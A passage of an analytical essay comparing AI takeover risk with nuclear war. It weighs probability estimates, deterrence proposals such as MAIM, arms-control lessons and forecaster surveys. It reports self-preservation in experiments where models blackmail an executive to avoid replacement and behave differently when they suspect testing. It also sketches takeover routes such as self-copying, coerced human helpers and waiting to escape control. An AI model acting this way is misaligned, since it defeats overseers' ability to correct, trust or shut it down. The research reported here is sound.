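In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several developers. The researchers gave each model a harmless business goal and access to a fictional company's email, which included plans to replace the model. In one scenario the model could avoid replacement by blackmailing an executive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%. Some models resorted to blackmail even after writing in their reasoning that it was wrong.

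This weakens the inference from GPT-4o's refusal, because a model can give the right moral reasons and still act against them. It is much weaker evidence that AI might take over, because the researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, and blackmailing one executive is far less than disempowering humanity. In a further test, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it stated the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated it was being tested.

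That gap makes any test harder to interpret. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) gives as one precondition for the danger that some systems will be aware of whether they are in training or in use. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that they had trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against covert actions. The rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the training also made the model more likely to recognise that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this explained part of the improvement.

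Developers have begun to rate the danger from their own models. In a pilot report in October 2025, Anthropic judged the risk that Claude Opus 4's misaligned actions would contribute to a later catastrophe to be very low but not completely negligible. METR, an independent research organisation, reviewed the report and agreed with the overall rating. Anthropic gave this rating mainly because it had found no sign of consistent dangerous goals and thought the model could not carry out complex sabotage without getting caught. The second reason weakens as models become more capable, so we can infer little from the rating about Claude Opus 4's successors.

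### Sudden and gradual takeovers

In a sudden takeover, a system quickly becomes very capable, perhaps because AI does most of the work of improving AI, and it escapes human control before anyone has had much practice correcting such systems. A gradual takeover starts with people handing over work to machines because the machines do it well.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent a widely used method of training language models on human ratings, described both in a 2023 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. He thinks the gradual version is the more typical way for things to go badly. In that version, AI systems write code that few people understand, run companies that deal mostly with other AI-run companies, and design marketing aimed at AI customers. The companies' owners can see whether a company made money but cannot judge the decisions behind the profit,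 so they can only reward results. People notice they are losing control, but the process continues.

Even then, Christiano expects the failure itself to be abrupt. Something happens that everyone recognises as bad, and people either use the evidence to correct the systems or fail to, in which case the failures escalate. In his example, which resembles a military coup, a country relies on AI-controlled forces for its defence, and those forces begin to misbehave during a war. Its leaders cannot safely switch them off, because the enemy's machines would still be running. Competition therefore pushes people to deploy systems they do not understand, and then makes those systems too dangerous to turn off.

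Christiano's example of a faster takeover begins in a more cautious world, where governments have agreed to keep AI out of high-stakes work such as fighting wars. The agreement would not bind an escaped AI system, which could copy itself and use AI for the work people had kept it out of. Its advantage would grow as AI improved. He thinks it would probably have human helpers too. It could fool or coerce some of them, and others might knowingly accept a substantial risk of takeover, especially if they did not expect a takeover to kill anyone.

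A gradual takeover should produce more warnings than a sudden one, which makes it easier to detect and, in principle, to stop. A long period without serious incidents would therefore be stronger evidence against a gradual takeover than against a sudden one.

### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith gave each of his six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. All six premises concern the period up to 2070.

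| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build the relevant systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
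| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

$$0.65\times0.80\times0.40\times0.65\times0.40\times0.95\approx0.05$$

The result is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Changing only the third and fifth premises, from 40% to 60%, more than doubles the original 5%, to almost 12%. Someone who now regards the first two premises as certain, and changes nothing else, gets about 10%. Someone persuaded by Thorstad might put the third premise at 5%, which lowers the original result to about 0.6%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises himself, the results ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

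One objection is that multiplying the probabilities of several premises makes the final estimate too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple stage fallacy. People are reluctant to call any premise nearly certain, so each extra premise lowers the total. Someone who never goes above 90% will get at most 53% after six premises and 28% after twelve, even if all of them are close to certain. People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. In a world where misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, for example, the next step may be more likely than it seems now. The conclusion could also be true even if one of the premises is false.

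Carlsmith replies that using fewer premises can hide how many things have to go wrong. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though he admits that by then he was used to thinking in terms of six. He accepts that some takeovers would not fit his premises, and says he would add a percentage point or two for them. But he also sees reasons to suspect that his estimate is too high, since detailed pictures of the future are usually wrong and most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it. The objection is a reason to think 5% could be too low, but it gives no way to tell by how much, and forecasters who guess the total directly have no obvious protection against error either.

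Surveys of AI researchers give figures of a similar size. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One group was asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and their median answer was 5%. Another group was asked about the same outcome happening because humans could not control AI, and their median was 10%. A narrower event cannot be likelier than a broader one that includes it, so the answers depend on the wording or on who got which question. The survey shows that many people in the field take the danger seriously, but it is poor evidence for any particular number.

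### Would a takeover kill people?

Carlsmith's total covers permanent disempowerment, including futures in which people live on under AI rule. In the interview, Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a takeover would kill people.

He gave several reasons why it might. AI systems might be unable to win a war against humans without mass killing, especially if they used biological weapons. They might destroy the ecosystems that people depend on, simply because protecting them takes resources. Or they might want to remove humans as a threat. *But why would the AI kill us?* includes the argument that an AI would have little reason to leave clever opponents in place.

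Christiano, by contrast, thinks the incentive to kill is weak. A system that had taken over could seize nearly everything people own and leave them powerless while killing only a small fraction of them. Keeping the rest alive would take very little of an AI-run economy's resources, so a system would need to care about them only slightly to do it. He expects AI systems to have messy, complicated motives, which could easily include a slight preference for not murdering people.

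Christiano's other reason is that a system deciding whether to kill everyone might not know whether it was in the real world or in a simulation. People who had succeeded in building safe AI could run such simulations to find out which systems would have spared humanity, and reward those systems with, say, a billionth of the universe. Because sparing people would take so few resources, even a small chance of the reward could make it worthwhile. Christiano thinks this reasoning probably works. Carlsmith thinks it unwise to depend on much more powerful systems having strategic reasons to be nice.

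Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, doubts that moderate disagreements about the death toll should change what people do now. The case for preventing a takeover is much the same whether someone expects it to kill 25% of humanity or 90%. The death toll matters more when comparing estimates, because a forecaster who gives a 10% chance of takeover and agrees with Christiano's even odds predicts only a 5% chance of a takeover that kills people.

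### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues ask instead how humanity could survive the next few thousand years. They find four main ways and see a serious obstacle to each.

The first is a technical plateau, in which AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity because the science is too hard. Some critics think that making language models larger will never teach them to plan, or that developers will run out of human-written text to train them on. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such problems might delay progress for decades, but are less likely to delay it for millennia when so many talented people are working on them with so much money.

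In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. This would be difficult because every company and country has a reason to continue while its rivals do, and many decision-makers do not believe in the danger. Accidents might change their minds. The *Hindenburg* disaster helped to end the age of passenger airships, but over a million people die on the roads each year and nobody has banned cars. Cappelen and colleagues think that to lead to a ban, an accident would have to be large, clearly the fault of an AI system, and hard to blame on some fixable detail. Safety research that prevents small accidents might also prevent the ban that would have stopped a large one. Cappelen and colleagues want researchers to think about how to make use of accidents that occur, but do not conclude that people should let them happen.

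Powerful systems might also have goals that give them no reason to destroy us. This is survival by alignment, and it requires only that the systems be indifferent to us, not that they be moral. A system interested only in pure mathematics might leave people alone. But it would still need electricity and computer chips, which people also want, and it might resist their attempts to control it. And if a system left for space and ignored humanity, its developers would go back to work on a more useful one.

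The remaining possibility is oversight, in which people reliably detect dangerous systems and shut them down. Every safeguard has some weak point, such as a tired operator or a switch that fails, and over thousands of years small risks add up, as the yearly risk of nuclear war does. Better AI might improve the safeguards, but Cappelen and colleagues expect periods when the danger grows faster than the protection. They also expect developers to take each safe system as a reason to build a stronger one.

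Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. It falls to 0.01% if each has a 90% chance of working, and rises to about 66% if each has a 10% chance. Cappelen and colleagues consider the most optimistic figures unreasonable, given the obstacles, and argue that it is hard to get the chance of destruction below 5%. To get it down to 5%, even someone who is 80% sure of a plateau needs to be 75% sure that alignment or oversight would work without one.

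The calculation is sound, but the 50% figure was chosen for convenience, not measured. The four chances are also harder to estimate than they look because the failures are related. A world that could not agree on a ban would probably have fierce competition, which would also leave developers less time for alignment and oversight. Anyone who estimates each chance without assuming that the earlier protections have failed will probably be too optimistic.

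The 6.25% is weak evidence for Carlsmith's 5%, because the two estimates measure different things. Carlsmith's runs to 2070, while the 6.25% covers thousands of years. Under the 6.25% estimate, humanity also counts as having survived if AI systems rule the world but leave people a good deal of freedom in their own lives, whereas Carlsmith would almost always call a permanent loss of control a catastrophe.

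## How alike are the two threats?

The five-step argument depends on nuclear weapons and advanced AI being threats in the same sense, but they can work in completely different ways. The 81 years without nuclear war can also be a sign that humanity will probably manage AI, but only if the things that prevented nuclear war could also prevent an AI takeover.

Because no takeover has happened, much of the AI column in this comparison is forecast.

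| | Nuclear weapons | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what does the harm | People who launch the weapons, on purpose or by mistake | AI systems with aims their makers did not intend, perhaps with human helpers |
| What restrains it | Fear of retaliation, backed by safeguards and treaties | Training, testing, human oversight and the law |
| Who can build it | Governments, nine of which have the weapons | A few rich companies at first, and more groups as costs fall |
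| Commercial value | Almost none | Very high |
| Warning given | Days or weeks in a crisis, but only minutes once missiles are in the air | Possibly years of smaller failures, possibly very little |
| Whether people can correct a failure | Leaders can stop a small exchange, and survivors of a large one might rebuild | People can fix early failures, but not a lasting loss of control |
| How others can check compliance | Counting missiles, inspecting plants and measuring nuclear material | Counting chips and inspecting data centres, which may not reveal what the chips are doing |
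| What lasting safety would look like | Disarmament that every country can verify, or restraint for as long as the weapons exist | A dependable way to build capable systems that do not seek power, or a ban that holds |

The row on restraint matters most, because deterrence is the usual explanation for the long nuclear peace.

### Why deterrence may not restrain an AI system

A government deters an attack by convincing the attacker that it would lose more than it could gain. Russia and the United States both keep missile submarines at sea that would probably survive a surprise attack, so a government that struck first would have to expect its own cities to be destroyed. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, adds that a nuclear attack crosses a clear line that the other side can respond to. The false alarms of 1979 and 1983 showed that it can be hard to tell whether an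 attack is real during the few minutes of an alert, but nobody would mistake an actual nuclear attack for routine activity.

Deterrence only works against an opponent who fears losing something and can be identified. Both superpowers met those conditions during the Cold War.

The threat of a shutdown might deter an AI system even if it feels no fear, because the takeover argument implies that a system with almost any goal would try to keep running. But while a nuclear-armed submarine can retaliate after its own country is in ruins, nobody would be able to punish an AI system after a successful takeover. Deterrence could therefore prevent only the attempts that the system expected to fail, and a patient system would wait for a better chance.

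People also might not know what to punish. A system could copy itself onto other computers, and its operators might mistake its first moves for a software fault or for hacking by a foreign government. If they destroyed one copy, the others would keep working towards the same goal.

Deterrence also implies a promise not to harm an opponent who holds back. Developers can hardly make that promise to a misaligned system, because they would want to retrain or replace it as soon as they discovered the problem. Anthropic's blackmail experiment, though artificial, shows how the prospect of replacement could provoke harmful behaviour instead of preventing it.

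### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Governments, unlike AI systems, have cities and economies that they fear losing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes deterring governments that might build or permit a dangerous system. The paper is concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A country that had it alone might dominate every rival, and a country that lost control of it might destroy everyone. In both cases, other powers would have good reason to wreck the project before it succeeded. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

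Under MAIM, a state that saw a rival making a bid for superintelligence would respond in steps, which might start with covert sabotage and escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and eventually attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks has suggested one trigger, an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM relies on pre-emption, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation, and they compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The threat could work even if the victim never found out who had sabotaged its project.

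The main criticism is that rivals would not know when to act. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares the proposal with seven conditions for successful deterrence and treats the lack of a usable red line as its biggest problem. AI takes over research gradually, as each new model does a little more of the work, so a country could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Foreign governments would also have to track this progress from outside. MAIM's supporters hope the threat of sabotage would persuade rivals to accept inspections, but MIRI points out that this is circular, because a state needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) raises the same difficulty.

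Sabotage might also achieve too little. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. Developers whose training run has been corrupted can return to a saved copy. And if sabotage would destroy only a country's AI project, the country would lose about as much by giving in to the threat, so a determined government might as well continue and hope the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja attribute this last point to Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation.

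Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need an exact red line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has shut down the American power grid. They add that in most projections an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. The power grid example is weaker than it looks, because shutting down a grid is a single hostile act that everyone would notice, while automating research is a series of small, profitable steps that companies take anyway.

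The two sides are closer on how long MAIM could last. Hendrycks and Khoja want it to hold for some years, until countries can agree on something easier to verify. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence might slow the most advanced projects for a while but could not plausibly stop progress permanently. If developers learned to protect their projects against hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a narrow workable range for security, which has to be strong enough to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing the most capable models but weak enough for rival governments to see what is happening and interfere.

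MAIM reverses one of the main lessons of the Cold War. Submarines and hardened silos made nuclear deterrence more stable because a country that could survive a first strike did not have to rush. MAIM requires AI projects to remain vulnerable, and Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting them in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) keeps to the Cold War lesson and argues that the United States should make its AI industry resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* likewise prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war. Whether the Cold War lesson applies depends on how decisive a lead in AI would be. A country that can withstand its rival's breakthrough has no need to attack first, but resilience would not help much against a rival that could disarm it within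 weeks.

Even if MAIM were perfectly stable, it would work only by stopping governments from building a misaligned system, and would not restrain one that was already running.

### Learning from failures

In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, a newspaper column of September 2026, Kluth uses two games to describe this problem. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. Over many rounds, they can punish betrayal and reward cooperation, so cooperation can become stable. Kluth thinks this happened during the Cold War. He compares the AI race to Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses, but both may die if neither swerves.

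People can learn from facing a threat repeatedly only if they survive the early encounters. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. AI developers can also learn from their own small incidents, but they could not learn from a permanent takeover. The countries that fought an all-out nuclear war would also learn too late, although people elsewhere might still rebuild and do better.

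### Uranium and computer chips

Governments could control the materials that dangerous technology requires, instead of threatening each other. For nuclear weapons, the material is highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors monitor civilian nuclear sites, assumes that a first bomb takes about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 or 8 kilograms of plutonium. Producing that material is usually the hardest part of building a bomb. It requires large, specialised plants and leaves traces that inspectors can detect.

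Hendrycks and colleagues compare advanced AI chips with enriched uranium, and the comparison is reasonable up to a point. Developers train the largest models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, which only a few factories can make. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the data centres that house these chips cost billions of dollars and produce so much heat that developers cannot easily hide them underground. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) focuses on AI development that needs very large numbers of chips, because rules for it look relatively easy to verify.

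But a finished AI model is a computer file, so someone who copies one, unlike someone who steals a bomb, can make as many more as they like. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it did. Chip limits go out of date too, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same AI capability from less computing, whereas physics limits how little uranium a bomb can use. A threshold that catches every dangerous training run today might miss some in five years.

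The biggest difference is that inspectors can measure how dangerous uranium is by its enrichment. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, and bomb makers prefer about 90%. No comparable measurement separates a safe AI training run from a dangerous one, even if inspectors count every chip in the data centre. MIRI observes that a model that is better at ordinary programming will probably be better at AI research too, and that developers have trouble predicting what their next model will be able to do.

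### What the nuclear treaties can teach

The first plan to control nuclear technology internationally failed within a year. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed at the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the mines. No country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, would give up its weapons once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted existing bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. That December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

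One sound lesson is that the order of concessions matters. Baruch asked the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and stop its bomb project while the United States kept its bombs and the knowledge to make more. China would see an American plan to freeze AI development in a similar way if the United States were ahead when the freeze began. The episode also suggests that acting early is not enough, since the plan came less than a year after Hiroshima and the Soviet project was already under way. But one attempt at the start of the Cold War does not show that international control is impossible, especially since Stalin might have rejected any version of the plan.

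The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, has done better. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. In return they received access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. Part of the credit belongs to American promises of protection, which gave countries like Japan and West Germany less reason to build their own weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

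Nuclear inspections had a serious gap at first. Iraq belonged to the treaty and admitted inspectors, but they visited only the sites it had declared, and they didn't discover its secret weapons programme until after the Gulf War of 1991. The IAEA then drew up an optional agreement that lets inspectors look for undeclared work. Inspectors under an AI treaty would need similar powers from the start, because a country could declare its commercial data centres and train a forbidden model somewhere else.

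The bargain behind the treaty would be harder to copy for AI. A country that agrees not to build nuclear weapons can still have nuclear power stations, and it gives up something it cannot sell and hopes never to use. Forgoing the most capable AI might mean losing new medicines, higher productivity and a good deal of tax revenue. Governments could offer each other the benefits of safer systems in exchange, but only if the valuable systems turn out not to be the dangerous ones.

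*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) adds that arms control is more likely to succeed where there are clear lines, and harder to sustain when many parties can get the technology or when one party's cheating encourages others to cheat. AI does badly on all three counts. But people who want AI treaties have few models to study besides nuclear arms control. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, it has produced more than a dozen international agreements with verification requirements, while the rest of arms control since the Second World War has produced only two major ones, one of which has collapsed.

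### Forecasters who rated both threats

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, allows a more direct comparison of the two threats. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chances of various disasters. Superforecasters are people with a strong record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. The participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams and then revised them. Nobody can yet check a forecast about 2100, so the organisers paid bonuses for persuasive written arguments and for correctly predicting what other participants would say.

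The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the human population falling below 5,000. The table gives the median final estimate in each group.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on that threat |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% |
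| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The superforecasters give the cleaner comparison because the same people rated both threats, whereas the expert column combines the answers of AI specialists with those of 13 nuclear specialists. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI about five times as likely to cause extinction. Dividing the median for extinction by the median for catastrophe gives a rough idea of how deadly they expected each kind of catastrophe to be. By this measure, about one nuclear catastrophe in 54 would end in extinction, compared with one AI catastrophe in six. The specialists' figures also imply that AI catastrophes would be deadlier, with one in four ending in extinction compared with one in 15 for nuclear catastrophes.

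Across all causes, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. This is true in percentage points, but the ratio between their extinction estimates was almost the same for both threats. The specialists' estimate was about 7.4 times the superforecasters' for nuclear weapons and 7.9 times for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the gap on nuclear weapons may reflect disagreement about nuclear winter more than about the chance of war.

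Four months of discussion did little to close these gaps, even though both sides had incentives to share their best arguments (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). People who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons, so the answers may partly reflect how dangerous each person thinks the world is in general. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The wording of a question can also change the answers. In a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the organisers asked for odds instead of percentages. Trained forecasters are probably less affected by wording, but a figure like 0.074% is still only a rough estimate.

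The tournament also did not ask specifically about AI takeover. A takeover that left most people alive would count as neither a catastrophe nor an extinction under its definitions. This makes AI look less dangerous relative to nuclear weapons than it would in a comparison of existential catastrophes.

By mid-2025 the organisers could check 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and the specialists 8.6%.

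This is a reason to give the superforecasters' AI figures less weight, because those figures depended partly on how soon they expected powerful AI. When asked to assume that very capable AI would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of AI extinction risk. But someone who misjudges how fast AI will improve can still be right that it will not kill everyone. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both did no better than simply predicting no change. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risk.

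### Does the pairing mislead?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is much more like electricity or the internet than like a weapon. They expect it to transform society, but over decades. Researchers may improve their methods quickly, but companies must still turn them into useful products, and hospitals, courts and power companies must change how they work. Where mistakes can kill people, regulators and managers want evidence before they trust a machine. A system that misunderstood its instructions badly enough to endanger humanity would probably fail at less important work first, and nobody would then give it more power.

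If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, modelling AI policy on nuclear policy could do harm. They oppose restricting AI to a few approved developers because that would make society dependent on those developers and their safeguards. They would rather make society better at withstanding misuse and accidents, which is a poor strategy against hydrogen bombs but a sensible one against most hazards of ordinary technology.

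*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, which may be right but is not evidence against the essay. Its more important claim is that superintelligent AI would change the world far more than ordinary technologies do. Scott Alexander had already argued in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that adoption need not be slow, because doctors and programmers can start using a chatbot without waiting for their employers to reorganise. The unexpectedly fast benchmark results do not settle this disagreement, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities can improve much faster than institutions change.

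Their filter also depends on dangerous systems visibly misbehaving in less important work. A clumsy system would, but one that behaved well only when it recognised a test might not. Slow adoption would help here too, by giving people longer to notice that the system behaved differently outside tests.

Another objection to the comparison is that nuclear weapons exist, while an AI capable of takeover is still hypothetical. The effects of a warhead on a city are well known, so the main uncertainty is whether people will use one. To estimate the risk of takeover, a forecaster also has to guess whether anyone will build a system capable of it and what goals that system would have. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

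Nuclear weapons were once hypothetical, as AI takeover is now, and the bombing of Hiroshima came less than seven years after the discovery of fission. But physicists could measure the energy that a splitting atom released and calculate what a chain reaction might do. Researchers have no comparable theory for predicting what goals a highly capable AI system will pursue. Estimates of takeover risk are therefore much less certain than estimates of the risk of nuclear war, and the true risk of takeover could be higher or lower than estimated.

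*Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford University's centre for international security (CISAC), objects to comparing AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack. It warns that the comparison could revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the worst moments of the nuclear arms race. A government that expects the first country with advanced AI to win everything has a strong reason to cut corners on safety. This is a good reason to choose comparisons carefully, but it does not make a takeover less likely.

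*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) compares the two threats in a way that avoids many of these objections, because its argument does not depend on AI working like a bomb. It uses the story of Arkhipov and the Soviet submarine to argue that humanity has avoided nuclear war more through luck than through wisdom, and should not rely on luck again with AI. If luck explains much of the nuclear record, that record would be a poor guide to how humanity will fare with AI, even if the two threats were almost identical.

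## Where does the figure of two or three threats per century come from?

The third step of the five-step argument turns a short list of threats into a rate. Nuclear weapons and AI make two threats in about a hundred years. Some people get three by adding engineered pandemics, which would start with germs deliberately made deadlier or more contagious. The figure of two or three per century comes only from this count, not from a model of how often dangerous technologies appear, and it has no obvious author.

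Paul Christiano has come close to this claim in interviews, but without giving a rate. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that humanity will probably encounter "a fair number of destructive technologies" over its whole future, and that several of them will likely pose existential risks. That could mean three in the next century or three in the next ten thousand years. In an earlier interview on Filan's AI safety research podcast (2021), he guessed that the difficulty of aligning AI makes the future 10% to 20% worse on average, and said that humanity cannot take many losses of that size before it has no potential left. This is the worry behind the five-step argument, but it concerns the size of each loss, not how often such losses occur.

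Other lists are longer or have different members. The web page for the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI* names nuclear war, engineered pandemics, climate catastrophe and unaligned AI. In *The Precipice*, Ord gives separate estimates for those four, for other environmental damage, and for unforeseen dangers. In his article *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), Bill Joy, a founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Someone can therefore easily find a list that supports a count of two, three or five.

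### A rate from two cases

Suppose everyone agreed on the list. Two cases would still say very little about the underlying rate, because chance alone makes small counts vary a lot. The standard way to describe this is the Poisson distribution, which applies to events that happen independently and at a constant average rate. If the average is $\lambda$ threats per century, the chance of exactly $k$ threats in a given century is

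$$P(k)=\frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

If the true average were one new threat per century, 37% of centuries would have none, 37% would have one, 18% would have two, and 8% would have three or more. So a century with two threats would not be surprising, even though that is twice the average.

For a count of two threats in a century, the 95% interval, which is the range of averages reasonably compatible with that count, runs from about 0.24 to 7.2 threats per century. If the average were 7.2, a century would have two or fewer threats only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 0.24, a century would have two or more only 2.5% of the time. These averages correspond to one new threat roughly every 14 years and every four centuries, respectively. Here is the same calculation for other lists and periods.

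| Threats counted | Period | Rate per century | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons only | 100 years | 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| Nuclear weapons and AI | 100 years | 2 | 0.2 to 7.2 |
| The same, plus engineered pandemics | 100 years | 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| The same, plus climate change | 100 years | 4 | 1.1 to 10.2 |
| Nuclear weapons and AI | 250 years | 0.8 | 0.1 to 2.9 |
| The same, plus engineered pandemics | 250 years | 1.2 | 0.2 to 3.5 |

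Even these intervals are probably too narrow, since the threats did not appear independently. One of the first jobs of ENIAC, an early American electronic computer, was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. AI and virus engineering both rely on the computers that came later. If a single burst of scientific progress produced all three threats, they are closer to one piece of evidence than three.

A more basic problem is that a count starting in 1945 includes the atomic bomb but none of the years humanity waited for it to appear. If buses come to a stop at random, once an hour on average, someone who arrives at a random time will see an average of one bus in the next hour, but someone who starts timing just as a bus pulls in, and counts that bus, will see an average of two. In the same way, if new threats came at random, once per century on average, a century that began with the atomic bomb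 would contain an average of two, including the bomb.

Two threats, nuclear weapons and AI takeover, in the 81 years since 1945 give the familiar figure of two or three per century, or about 2.5. Excluding nuclear weapons, because their arrival set the start of the period, lowers the rate to about 1.2.

A better starting point is the beginning of industrialisation, about 250 years ago. Science and industry were then starting to change fast enough that a new technology might endanger everyone, and the date does not depend on when any of the listed threats appeared. Two or three threats in 250 years give a rate of 0.8 to 1.2 per century. The starting point is still a choice, but starting with the first humans, which would give two threats in 2,000 centuries, would be useless for forecasting because hunter-gatherers could not have built either technology. As a single estimate, about one per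 century is easier to defend than two or three, though the intervals in the table easily include both.

### What belongs on the list?

The list includes nuclear weapons because they exist, and AI takeover because many researchers expect it to become possible. Counting each as one full threat treats the forecast about AI as if it had already come true. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance that AI capable of a takeover will appear by 2045 should count 1.7 threats, rather than two, in the century after the first atomic bomb.

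Forecasts of new threats also have a mixed record. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler warned that tiny machines able to copy themselves might spread out of control and consume the living world, a scenario that became known as grey goo. Bostrom's 2002 ranking put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first. But in 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that a grey goo accident was unlikely, because manufacturers would not need machines that could replicate in the wild. Nobody has built such a machine. Someone estimating the arrival rate of new threats would probably have included nanotechnology in 2002 but would probably leave it out today.

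The fear that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere raises the same difficulty. So does the worry that collisions inside two large particle accelerators, which opened in 2000 and 2008, might create something that would swallow the Earth. If these scares count, the twentieth and early twenty-first centuries had five or six threats instead of two or three.

Counting those scares need not make the future look any more dangerous. Humanity came through each of them unharmed, so including them makes threats more frequent but less deadly on average. Two threats per century that each have a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe produce the same expected number of catastrophes as four that each have a 5% chance. It is a mistake to include false alarms when estimating how often threats occur but leave them out when estimating how likely each threat is to end in catastrophe.

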